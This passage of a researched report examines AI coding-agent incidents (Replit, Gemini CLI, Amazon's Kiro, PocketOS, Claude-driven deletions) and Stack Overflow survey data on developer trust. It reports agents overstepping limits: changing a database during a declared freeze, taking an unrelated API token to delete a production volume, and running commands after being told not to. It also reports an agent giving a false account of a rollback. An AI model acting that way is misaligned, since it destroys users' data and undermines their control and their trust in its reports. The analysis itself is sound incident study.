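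The false statement about the rollback isn't good evidence of deceit either. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The Stack found that the public quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. A model without information about the rollback could easily give a confident wrong answer.

Investigators would learn more from a log of the commands, the account that ran them and the exact text the model received. Lemkin published many screenshots, but The Stack noted that he had not posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. His evidence is strong enough to establish that the agent deleted the records during a declared freeze, which Masad's reply largely corroborates, but not to establish why.

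### Who was to blame at Replit

The Stack blamed Lemkin more than most commentators did. It called "production" a grand word for a hastily built pet project, and said he had been gullible to accept the agent's answer about the rollback without checking the manual.

That criticism is fair about the recovery, since reading one page could have spared him the fright, but it doesn't excuse the deletion. Nothing in the manual would have let him enforce a freeze, and the shared database was Replit's design. An experienced user could have connected a second database from another provider, but Replit marketed its service to people with no coding skills, who had little reason to know they needed one. Fast Company, whose report *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes, drew the milder lesson that vibe coders may overestimate or misunderstand what agents can do.

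The agent overstepped by changing the database after Lemkin had told it to change nothing. It may have made a simple error, such as misreading an empty result as a broken table, but the freeze applied to well-meant repairs too. Replit's design let the unauthorized command delete live records, and Masad accepted that his company should have made this impossible.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

On 21 July 2025, days after Lemkin's posts, Anuraag Gupta lost a folder of files to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* describes him as a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware who was experimenting with vibe coding and did not consider himself a developer. He had asked the agent to move the files from his experiments with Claude into a new folder.

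A report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, summarizes Gupta's analysis of what went wrong. The agent's command to create the new folder failed, but it carried on as if the folder existed. When the Windows move command receives a destination that doesn't exist, it treats the destination as a new name for the file. An invented folder with three files shows the effect:

| Agent's command | What Windows does | Files left |
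|---|---|---|
| Move notes.txt to "archive" | Renames notes.txt to "archive" | archive (the notes), plan.txt, code.py |
| Move plan.txt to "archive" | Renames plan.txt to "archive", replacing the notes | archive (the plan), code.py |
| Move code.py to "archive" | Renames code.py to "archive", replacing the plan | archive (the code) |

Only the last file survived, and it had the wrong name. When Gupta couldn't find the new folder, he asked the agent to undo the moves. It searched for files in a folder that had never existed, then wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically."

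Gupta's case is a poor example of overreach, though people often mention it alongside Lemkin's. The agent tried to move the files as Gupta had asked, but it did not check first that the destination folder existed. He had not given it excessive access either, because no agent can move files without permission to change them. A backup would have saved the files, as would an agent that copied each file and checked the copy before removing the original.

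In a blog post on recovery from AI mistakes, Vanlightly instead groups the two cases because each agent broke something and then couldn't repair it. That comparison fits the facts better, since Lemkin recovered his data only by ignoring the agent's advice and Gupta had no saved state to return to.

### Outages at Amazon

In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI tools had contributed to outages at Amazon (quoted in Orosz, 2026, *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*). In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to calculate their costs. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which the software ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

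Amazon disputed that account in a public statement. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

The two versions are compatible. Kiro may have chosen a drastic fix, and the excessive access somebody had given it explains only why the deletion succeeded, not why the agent attempted it. Neither the newspaper nor Amazon has published the engineers' request or the limits they set, so it isn't possible to tell whether Kiro overstepped. Deletion went well beyond the request if the engineers asked for a small fix, but was a bad choice within it if they asked Kiro to repair the environment by any means.

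In March the Financial Times reported on a separate run of outages in Amazon's retail business. According to an internal briefing note, "Gen-AI assisted changes" were among several contributing factors, and safeguards for new uses of the technology were not yet fully established. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had been caused by AI-written code. "AI-assisted" can also describe a change that a person requested, read and approved. An outage caused by such a change would be a failure of code and review, and would be little evidence of overreach.

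Orosz holds the engineers responsible. He argues that if he deletes two lines of code and the server crashes, nobody blames his text editor, so whoever runs an agent without guardrails should answer for what it does. This works well as a rule about accountability, since an agent can't bear the consequences, but it doesn't fully explain the cause. Unlike a text editor, an agent chooses which lines to delete, and the person directing it may not foresee the method it will pick. Orosz partly concedes this, noting that developers learn only by experience how agents go wrong and that large companies press them to use agents heavily.

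The Amazon reports describe interrupted services and don't mention lost customer data. They show that the same mistake can do more harm in a large organization than in Lemkin's experiment. At Amazon, one bad release can affect millions of customers (Fortune, 2026).

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

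According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets software send commands to Railway's systems, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete volumes.

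The agent then sent one request to Railway, which deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the database's backups, which were on the same volume. His most recent other backup was three months old.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms piece together the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. When he posted his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

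Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports Crane's announcement on 27 April that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Railway's account of the incident, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups away from its main site. The deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel. The early reports of a total loss were therefore wrong, though they matched what Crane could see at the time.

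Crane and Railway agree on what request the agent sent and where it got the token, but they disagree about Railway's permission system. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access and could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, such as ones limited to a single project, but acknowledged that the process for creating a token hadn't made the choice clear. He also acknowledged that customers who deleted a volume in the control panel had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

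PocketOS is a stronger case of overreach than Replit or Gemini CLI because the agent took a credential that Crane had created for another purpose and used it to destroy something he hadn't asked it to touch. Abdelwahab likewise wrote that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. This conclusion doesn't depend on the agent's "confession", which Crane published in full and called an admission on the record. In it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is plausible, and if it's true, the agent made a mistake as well as overreaching, but the explanation has the same weakness as the one Lemkin received.

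The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. The agent did have that access, but Crane says he didn't know the token could delete anything. He had still left a powerful, long-lived token where the agent could read it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. He had written safety rules into his project, and the agent broke them. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," he wrote, meaning that an agent's standing instructions can't replace a permission check.

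Crane also blamed Cursor for advertising protections that had failed before. He wrote that in December 2025 a Cursor staff member had acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from making changes until the user approves a plan. After a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. A mode like this restricts the agent's access only if the software blocks the commands. Days after the PocketOS deletion, Tom's Hardware had found no public response from Cursor or Anthropic.

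### Reports from the second half of 2026

Similar accounts kept appearing as the models improved. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who posted on Reddit in July. While redesigning some pages of his website, he had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure by itself.

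The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare the database's structure with an older description of it. Prisma makes this comparison in a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, so Prisma emptied that and began rebuilding it from the older description. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two that the description didn't include disappeared. The losses included user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The developer recovered most of the information from backups and other sources but had to rebuild the site.

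This looks like an error made far worse by unnecessary access. The developer had authorized work on the database's structure, and a comparison was a reasonable step, but the agent chose the wrong target. If the developer had given it a test database, the same mistake would have done almost no harm. The agent also stopped to check for damage and immediately told him that it had destroyed the database. That message is credible because he could check the tables himself. He had less reason to rely on its explanation of the mix-up.

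In September another Reddit user reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the post, but the user later removed it, so the evidence is weak. The user had asked the agent to repair software for analysing stock-option prices, which included rebuilding a testing environment. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the environment contained junctions, Windows links that look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the working files and deleted those too.

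The deletion also wrecked the project's version history, which was stored only on that machine. If the account is accurate, the agent misunderstood which files belonged to the test environment. The developer's request to rebuild that environment plausibly authorized deleting its old contents, but not the other files the agent deleted. Other Reddit users blamed the developer for having no backup elsewhere, but the missing backup only made the loss permanent and did not cause the deletion.

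One widely reported deletion may not have involved AI. In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, had to postpone the show to 2027 while editors recut it from the raw footage. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved. TV4's programme director also blamed a failed backup. TV4 commissioned the show, so it isn't neutral, but Aftonbladet relied on unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* included TV4's denial but still opened by blaming an AI agent.

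## How developers and the press turned against vibe coding in 2025

Programmers were criticizing vibe coding within weeks of Karpathy's post, months before Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's records. They made four objections over the year. Some complained that agents exceed their instructions, the only one of the four objections that a strictly obedient agent would address. Others thought the code was insecure or hard to maintain, or feared that developers would stop understanding their own systems. Still others didn't mind the tools but disliked the name, which they thought made serious work sound careless.

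### Code that nobody has read

Soon after Karpathy's post, an engineer building an AI development tool replied to it on the blog nmn.gl. The engineer used AI every day but had run into its limits. When customers' payments went unrecognized, the engineer could find the bug only by working through the payment logic, which ChatGPT had helped write. Another AI-written feature worked, but the engineer couldn't make it faster without understanding it, and rewrote it from scratch. The engineer also found that some AI-written login code exposed the secret keys to an OpenAI account to anyone who inspected the network traffic.

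A reviewer could catch a defect like the exposed keys, and a better model might avoid it. The slow feature is a different problem because it did what the engineer had asked, yet nobody could change it. Better models don't solve this, and they may make it worse by giving people fewer reasons to read the code.

In spring 2025, the engineer Sergey Tselovalnikov argued in an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *There is No Vibe Engineering* that vibe coders never see the implementation, so they inevitably ignore engineering concerns, many of which are hard to express in a prompt anyway. Willison, who enjoyed vibe coding for experiments, had told a journalist in March that using it to reach a production codebase was "clearly a terrible idea". He explained that most professional work consists of changing existing systems, so somebody has to understand them. He also warned that developers often face pressure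 to put a good enough prototype into production.

The engineer Addy Osmani collected many such complaints in a 2025 essay, *Vibe Coding: Revolution or Reckless Abandon?* One developer had seen an AI add sensitive endpoints (the addresses through which other software reaches an app) without requiring a login, and alter existing endpoints so that they skipped permission checks. Osmani presented the alterations as security holes that a careful reader would have caught, though they may also have been unrequested. Another developer, Lucas Aguiar, pointed out that a model can write a thousand lines in minutes, far faster than anyone can absorb them. When something breaks, the frustrated user explains the problem to the model again without knowing what it has built.

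### Karpathy's leash

By the spring of 2025 Karpathy was working quite differently on code he cared about, according to a post of his reproduced in *Coding with LLMs* (Grady, 2025). He gave the model all the relevant files and described one small change. Before asking for any code, he asked for a few possible approaches with their pros and cons, and picked one. Once the model had drafted the code, he looked up any functions he didn't know, asked for explanations and sometimes went back to try another approach. Then he tested the change, saved it to version history and began the next one. He wanted to keep "a very tight leash" on what he called an "over-eager junior intern savant", which had encyclopedic knowledge but bluffed constantly and had little taste.

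Karpathy expanded on this in June in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk for the start-up investor Y Combinator. He said a 1,000-line diff was no use to him, even if it arrived instantly, because he still had to check it for bugs and security problems. He always worked in small increments and advised people to write more concrete prompts, because vague ones are more likely to produce results that fail the user's checks and need another attempt. He liked that Cursor let him choose how much to hand over, from completing a line to changing anything in the project, and called this choice an "autonomy slider".

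Karpathy complained about agents that do too much, but he exempted vibe coding. He said everything was "nice and great" if he was only vibe coding, but an "overreactive agent" got in his way when he was trying to get work done, which was when he read the diffs.

In October, Andrej Karpathy released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that anyone can use to train a small chatbot for roughly $100. He described it as "basically entirely hand-written", with help from autocomplete, because the Claude and Codex agents he tried had been "net unhelpful". Gizmodo's *Even the Inventor of ‘Vibe Coding’ Says Vibe Coding Can’t Cut It* treated this as an admission.

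Karpathy gave his reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Nanochat trains on eight processors, which have to combine their results as they go. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for such work, has a standard component for this, but Karpathy had deliberately written his own. The models kept suggesting the standard one. They also added error handling he didn't want and called outdated functions, and he felt they were bloating the code.

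The extra error handling resembles the over-editing that Zhu and colleagues later measured. But Karpathy mainly blamed the models' lack of ability. They had learned from typical code, so they kept misreading an unconventional program. He still thought agents were good at routine code.

Nanochat was not entirely "hand-written" either. Karpathy told Patel that he had partly vibe coded its report generator, which wasn't critical. He had also done some vibe coding on the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model. The tokenizer was in Rust, a language fairly new to him, but he had tests and a Python version that he fully understood. Two months later, in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) gave the same tokenizer as an example of what vibe coding makes possible. He had therefore hardly changed his mind in October, as he had been using a stricter routine for serious code since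 the spring.

### Objections to the name

Willison kept defending the narrow meaning of vibe coding. In May 2025 he complained that two forthcoming books with the term in their titles, one by Gene Kim and Steve Yegge and the other by Osmani, used it "entirely incorrectly". By February 2026 Osmani was promoting a book called *Beyond Vibe Coding*.

Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, called the name "vibe coding" unfortunate in the spring of 2025. He thought it misled engineers into thinking they could just go with the vibes, when a day of coding with AI left him mentally exhausted. He still supported the tools, and later told a conference audience, "Don't code by hand," according to ITPro's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng thinks everyone should learn programming*.

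O'Brien (2025), in *Engineers buck against ‘vibe-coding’ label, saying responsibility still lies with the humans*, reported a similar view from inside Anthropic for the Associated Press that September. Cat Wu, the project manager of Claude Code, said she didn't use the term because responsibility lies with the engineers. But she also described working in a way where "you're not looking at every single line of code", which is fairly close to Karpathy's original description. Her objection was mostly about who is responsible for the result, and much less about how closely anyone reads the code.

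Ng and Wu both wanted people to use AI more, so their dislike of the name isn't evidence of falling trust. Philip Walsh, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, was harsher in the same article. He said people were misreading Karpathy if they thought those without technical skills could vibe code business-ready software, because the results lacked the needed quality, security and scalability.

### The autumn "hangover"

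In September 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, boasted on X that AI had generated nearly half of the company's code. Mark Sullivan opened his Fast Company article *The vibe coding hangover is upon us* with the ridicule that followed. Jack Zante Hays, who worked on AI development tools at PayPal, told him that AI tools can handle a small codebase, but once it reaches a certain size they "start to break more than they solve". Hays said inexperienced users made this worse because their requests could change 60 things at once without any testing.

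Will Wilson, of the software-testing company Antithesis, described two kinds of trouble. "Toxic waste" was code that someone has to decipher long afterwards, which may take longer than writing it would have. "Evil genies" were tools that fulfil an incomplete request in the worst possible way. This is nearly the opposite of overeagerness, because the tool follows the wording of the request and neglects what the user forgot to mention. Wilson also suspected that AI had written the faulty code behind a breach at Tea, a dating-safety app that left 72,000 images exposed. His evidence was that the breach resembled other cases. He also had a commercial interest, since he said worries about AI code were bringing Antithesis customers.

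The same month, reporters found programmers who made money repairing such code. A 404 Media reporter had first seen a LinkedIn meme about "vibe coding cleanup specialists" but couldn't confirm that the people in it earned anything (*The Software Engineers Paid To Fix Vibe Coded Messes*). Hamid Siddiqi, however, who sold repairs on the freelance site Fiverr, reported 15 to 20 regular clients. He fixed problems such as inconsistent page designs and slow code, according to Slashdot's post of the same title.

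In *Amateurs Using AI to “Vibe Code” Are Now Begging Real Programmers*, Landymore counted more than 230 Fiverr results for "vibe code fixer". Over 300 programmers had signed up to VibeCodeFixers.com. The site's founder said most vibe coders were product managers, salespeople or small-business owners, and that they often ran up AI fees late in a project by adding features that broke the app.

Those figures count people offering repairs and are weak evidence of how many customers they had. The trade was also older than the backlash. Siddiqi said he had started in late 2023, more than a year before Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding". Boing Boing's *Humans fixing bad vibe code for good money* (2025) compared the work to rescuing company websites built by cheap amateurs, which web developers have done since the 1990s.

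Some vibe coders were disappointed too. In August, Willison (2025) quoted a Reddit user who asked what the point was if they still had to pay a developer to look at the code. Cendyne (2025) argued in *Vibe Coding's Hype for non-developers is over* that people without technical skills had finally discovered that AI couldn't write software on its own. Cendyne defended Karpathy, whose idea of vibe coding for weekend projects had been much more modest.

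### How much of the criticism concerned overreach

If unrequested changes and the Replit deletion had caused the backlash, they should feature prominently in the press coverage. Four general articles from autumn 2025 provide a rough test. This test excludes the July reports about Replit because they were bound to focus on the deletion.

| Article | Main complaint | Unrequested changes | Deleted database |
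|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Company | Bugs, security and upkeep | One engineer says Claude Code now usually avoids them | One paragraph on Replit |
| Landymore | Poor software built by amateurs | None | One sentence, with no names |
| O'Brien | The name, and who is responsible | None | None |
| Gizmodo | Agents' failure on nanochat, and time spent on fixes | None | None |

Two of the four writers mentioned a deletion, but neither built an argument on it, and Sullivan put the Replit loss in the wrong month. The only comment about scope was favourable. Hays told Sullivan that he was coming to trust Claude Code because it could usually fix the code he pointed it to "without invasively touching code" elsewhere. Four articles are a small sample, and readers may remember a sentence about a wiped database better than a long discussion of upkeep. But the main complaints were already circulating by the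 spring, so the Replit loss can't have started them, though it gave critics a vivid example.

Later accounts gave more prominence to the deletion of production databases. Sullivan's "hangover" article in Fast Company was mostly about ordinary bugs and maintenance. *What Users Want When Vibe Coding*, published by Snyk, which sells security tools, cites the "hangover" but sums up the hard part of vibe coding as maintaining "mystery code that deletes production databases".

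Resentment of the industry's promises explains some of the anger better than overreach does, since many of the vibe coders in these articles couldn't read a diff and would seldom have noticed an agent exceeding its instructions. Armstrong's critics were reacting to a boast. Karpathy told Patel that the industry was "making too big of a jump" and trying to pretend the results were amazing, perhaps to raise money. Fortune (2025) contrasted him with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had called 2025 "the year of AI agents". Cendyne accused executives of using AI as an excuse to cut jobs. Programmers could also resent quotas for the share of code that AI had to generate, even if they had never seen an agent overreach. Some managers were setting such quotas by January 2026, according to *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026), an essay from the AI company fast.ai.

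### The case for vibe coding

Karpathy defended vibe coding in the same June talk where he complained about overreactive agents. He had built a basic iPhone app in Swift in a day without knowing the language. He showed a video of children vibe coding and predicted that it would be a "gateway drug" to software development. In his December review, he argued that ordinary people gain more from language models than professionals do. He wrote that professionals also gain, because they can produce software that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. He had vibe coded whole apps just to find a single bug, then thrown them away.

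In *Agentic Engineering*, Osmani (2026) approved of vibe coding for prototypes, personal scripts and learning. If a personal script breaks, its only user can generate another. Some people have also sold vibe-coded software. In his earlier essay, Osmani mentioned the developer Levelsio, who reportedly made more than $80,000 within weeks from a vibe-coded game, though his large online following helped.

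Few critics objected to vibe coding prototypes. It is harder to turn a prototype into something other people can use, as Karpathy found with MenuGen, an app he vibe coded that turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. He had a demo running on his laptop in a few hours, but adding logins, payments and hosting took him another week.

In April 2026, Karpathy described a flaw in the MenuGen app at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia, as quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. The agent had linked each customer's Google login to their payment account by matching email addresses, which failed when someone used one address to log in and another to pay. A person testing the app with a single address would see nothing wrong.

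The companies selling these tools had no good answer for users who can't program. Anton Osika, the head of Lovable, which lets people build apps by chatting, told Sullivan that all code should be reviewed before publication, whether a person or an AI wrote it. That is sound advice, but many of the people Lovable appeals to would have to hire a programmer to follow it.

### From vibe coding to agentic engineering

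In February 2026, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", as Willison recorded. The newer models stayed on long tasks and finished them. Karpathy acknowledged "a number of asterisks", and others had found agents useful much earlier. Willison had disagreed with him in October 2025, writing that good coding agents were "here already".

On 4 February, in a post reproduced in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026), Karpathy proposed the name "agentic engineering" for professional work with agents. He expected programmers to leave 99% of the coding to agents, which they would direct and oversee. The aim was to work faster without losing quality, and he thought people could learn to do it well. He had distinguished vibe coding from work with agents less clearly in October, when he told Patel that typing a request and letting the model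 carry it out was vibe coding, and added, "That's the agents."

Osmani took up the new name that day. He had considered Willison's "vibe engineering" but thought "vibe" would alarm a chief technology officer who heard it applied to the company's payment system. In his strict version of agentic engineering, the developer writes a plan first, reviews each diff as carefully as a colleague's, and rejects any module they can't explain.

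At the Sequoia event, Karpathy said that vibe coding raises the floor by letting everyone do more with software, while agentic engineering preserves the standard that professional software already had to meet. His own habits fell somewhere between the two. He said that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected an agent, that he trusted the system more and more, and "then I was vibe coding". The code worked, but when he looked at it, it sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack" because it was bloated, repetitive and brittle.

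In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, still held that production code written by Claude should meet a higher bar than code written by a person (Willison, 2026). He said Anthropic enforced this with a large set of tests and automated reviews, and that without them "you can end up with a mess". These checks address quality and security more than the complaint that developers no longer understand their systems, which grew more prominent as agents took on more of the work.

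404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* cites a designer at a technology company who said that staff were ordered to use agents for broad changes across the codebase, and that nobody could judge whether so much code was well written or secure. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes a senior engineer who took up Claude Code enthusiastically, then twice crashed his company's product with features it had generated. His boss threatened to fire him if it happened again. The engineer admitted that it was easy to skip reviewing the output when everyone was trying to work ten times faster, and he went back to writing most of his code by hand.

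Newport's readers were divided. One had built several new projects with Claude Code since the start of 2026, some of which earned money, and used a second model to review the first one's work. Another, who couldn't program, had made a timer app they had long wanted. A third had used Anthropic's Fable model to fix a difficult bug in an unfamiliar part of a project. This reader spent several days going over the code, asked for a few adjustments and got it through a stringent review by colleagues, but a week later could barely explain the fix to a manager.

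## What surveys measured about developers' trust

The critics of 2025 were a small group who chose to post or whom journalists chose to quote. Reporters and executives often cited the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to show how many developers shared the critics' doubts. The 2025 survey is the best-known evidence that trust in AI coding tools fell that year, but it is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested, partly because Stack Overflow changed who answered the question about trust.

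### Stack Overflow's 2025 survey

Stack Overflow (2025) ran the survey from 29 May to 23 June 2025, kept 49,009 responses from 177 countries and excluded about 15,000 others. It recruited people mainly through its own website, blog, newsletters and social media, and acknowledged that heavy users of the site were more likely to notice the invitation. The sample is large but may not be typical of developers in general.

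Stack Overflow published these results on AI:

| Subject | Result | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of AI output | 33% trust it, 46% distrust it | 33,244 |
| Using AI tools for development | 60% favourable, 20% unfavourable | 33,412 |
| Problems encountered | 66% had met answers that were "almost right, but not quite" | 31,476 |
| Vibe coding as part of professional work | 72% no, a further 5% emphatically no | 26,564 |
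| AI agents at work | 31% use them, 17% plan to, 38% have no plans to | 31,877 |

Favourable views had been above 70% in 2023 and 2024. Trust varied considerably between groups. Among people with more than ten years' experience, 20.7% highly distrusted the output and 2.5% highly trusted it. In India 56% of developers trusted it, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany, so the overall figure could change simply because different countries took part.

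The 66% figure shows how many respondents had ever received an almost-right answer, but not how often, because respondents ticked every problem they had encountered. Of the same respondents, 45% ticked that debugging AI-generated code took more time.

The vibe coding result depends heavily on the definition. Stack Overflow defined the term for respondents as "the process of generating software from LLM [large language model] prompts". Taken literally, that covers most people who ask an AI to write a program, whether or not they read the code. Yet 77% answered no when asked about vibe coding, in a survey where 84% used AI tools or planned to. Respondents may have had in mind the narrower practice of not reading the code, or disliked the label, as Andrew Ng and Cat Wu did. News reports also changed the definition. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*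 describes vibe coding as letting AI and intuition guide the process.

Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, got a very different result when it surveyed 1,149 developers. In its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 48% said they used AI for "vibe coding / creating new projects with mostly AI-generated code". Some of them probably would not have chosen an option that said only "vibe coding". Neither survey measured how many developers accept code without reading it.

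### One result reported as 33%, 29% and 31%

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 3.1% of respondents highly trusted the accuracy of AI output and 29.6% somewhat trusted it, a total of 32.7%. But *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), the Stack Overflow blog post that announced the results, reported a fall from 40% to "just 29%".

Those two numbers match the "somewhat trust" answers alone. Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) put that group at 40.3%, with another 2.7% who highly trusted the output. Whoever wrote the post seems to have left out the people with the most trust and dropped the decimals. The slip makes trust look lower in both years but hardly affects the decline:

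- With both groups included, trust fell from 43.0% to 32.7%, or 10.3 percentage points.
- With "somewhat trust" alone, it fell from 40.3% to 29.6%, or 10.7 points.

The lower figure, 29%, still spread. SiliconANGLE's *The AI trust gap* repeated it in February 2026. In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said that trust had dropped from about 40% to about 30%.

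In October 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) contrasted its new trust figure with "31% last year", but 32.7% of all respondents had trusted AI output in 2025. Some subgroups did come to 31%, including developers with more than ten years' experience, but Stack Overflow presented the number as the overall result. It most likely came from a July 2025 press release, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), which reported that *distrust* had risen to 46% from 31% the year before. If so, Stack Overflow compared trust in 2026 with distrust in 2024. The number could also be the share of respondents who used agents in 2025, which was 31%. The "all time" in the press release's title goes back only to 2023, when Stack Overflow began asking about AI tools.

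The announcement also swapped two figures, the 66% for almost-right answers and the 45% for time-consuming debugging. A sentence on the results site gave 29% as the share of professional developers who believed AI tools struggled with complex tasks, but 29% was the share who rated the tools good or very good at them. The tables of answers are therefore safer to quote than the text describing them.

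### Who answered in 2024 and 2025

A more serious problem with the measured decline in trust is that Stack Overflow appears to have put the 2024 trust question only to people who used AI. That year, 60,907 people told Stack Overflow whether they used AI tools, and 61.8% of them, about 37,600, said yes. The trust question drew nearly the same number of answers, 37,302.

In 2025 the survey evidently asked nearly all respondents about trust, including those who did not use AI tools. The trust question drew 33,244 answers, almost as many as the 33,662 for the question about use, although 21.5% of respondents did not use AI tools. People who avoid a tool are less likely to trust it, so including them would lower measured trust even if no user had changed their mind.

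The published figures allow a rough correction. Write *u* for the share of AI users who trusted the output in 2025 and *n* for the share of non-users who did. Then

0.785*u* + 0.215*n* = 32.7%.

If none of the non-users trusted the output, *n* is zero and *u* is 41.7%, its highest possible value. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI in the 2025 survey. Daily users made up 47.1% of respondents and weekly users 17.7%, so they contributed 28.4 percentage points to the total. If nobody who used AI less often trusted it, *u* would be 28.4 divided by 0.785, or 36.2%, which is the lower limit.

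Trust among AI users in 2025 was therefore between about 36% and 42%, compared with 43% in 2024. It probably fell, but by one to seven points rather than ten. The calculation assumes that the same people answered both questions, which is nearly true.

The drop in favourable views has the same weakness. In 2024 the number of answers matched the number of people who used AI tools or planned to, and 72% of the answers were favourable. In 2025 people with no plans to use AI also answered, making up 16.2% of the sample, and the favourable share was 59.7%. If none of them viewed the tools favourably, the share among everyone else was 71.2% (59.7 / 0.838), almost the same as in 2024. Some of them probably did, so the real figure would be lower, but much of the fall from 72% to 60% may come from adding people who had already decided against AI.

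In *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), Stack Overflow looked back at both years without mentioning this change. When discussing students' trust, it instead cautioned that the 2025 survey had introduced a neutral option, but the 2024 survey already had one, which 26.6% of all respondents chose.

Developers' opinions of AI tools on complex tasks appear to have worsened modestly. In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, 36% of respondents rated the tools good or very good at such tasks, and 43% rated them bad or very poor. The 2025 survey added an option for people who didn't know or didn't use AI for complex tasks. Among those who gave a rating, 36% were again positive, while the negative share rose to 48%.

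### Whether overeager agents could explain the distrust

Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's records in July 2025, weeks after Stack Overflow's survey closed, so the incident cannot have influenced the answers. Stack Overflow published the results on 29 July, soon after the incident, which made it easy to connect the two. The complaints about Claude 3.7 on Cursor's forum predate the survey and could have affected the answers.

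Stack Overflow's survey asked about the accuracy of AI output but not about changes that the user hadn't requested. The forum user whose page Claude spoiled while removing unused labels might have answered "distrust", or might have ticked "almost right, but not quite" in the list of problems, but many almost-right answers simply contain a bug. Respondents could also write in a problem, and 11.6% did, but the published table doesn't break down what they wrote.

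Only 30.9% of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey used AI agents at work, so most had no agent that could overreach. By comparison, 45.7% distrusted the accuracy of AI output. Even if every agent user was distrustful, about a third of the distrustful respondents did not use agents. The true share was probably higher, since it is unlikely that all agent users distrusted AI output. However, Stack Overflow defined agents as software that works with "minimal to no direct human intervention", so someone who approved each step in Cursor might reasonably have answered no.

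Daily users reported more trust in AI than weekly users (49% versus 30%). This is the opposite of what we would expect if daily use usually destroyed trust. But each person answered the survey only once, and anyone who had given up on AI after a bad experience would no longer count as a daily user. Developers who trusted AI from the start may also have chosen to use it more.

Many developers already doubted AI output before coding agents became common. In 2024, 66% of those who answered a question about their team's difficulties with AI tools cited distrust of the output, and 63% cited the tools' lack of context about the codebase. This was before Anthropic released Claude Code and Karpathy coined "vibe coding".

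Erin Yepis, the Stack Overflow analyst who discussed the 2025 results with the press, didn't attribute the change to overreach either. She told LeadDev that AI tools give a poor experience when people use them for general tasks they already know how to do, and that trust was becoming more realistic. These interpretations are reasonable, but the survey didn't ask respondents why their opinion had changed. It also can't show whether almost-right answers, the announcement's own explanation, had become more common, because the question about frustrations was new in 2025.

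### The 2026 survey and its 87%

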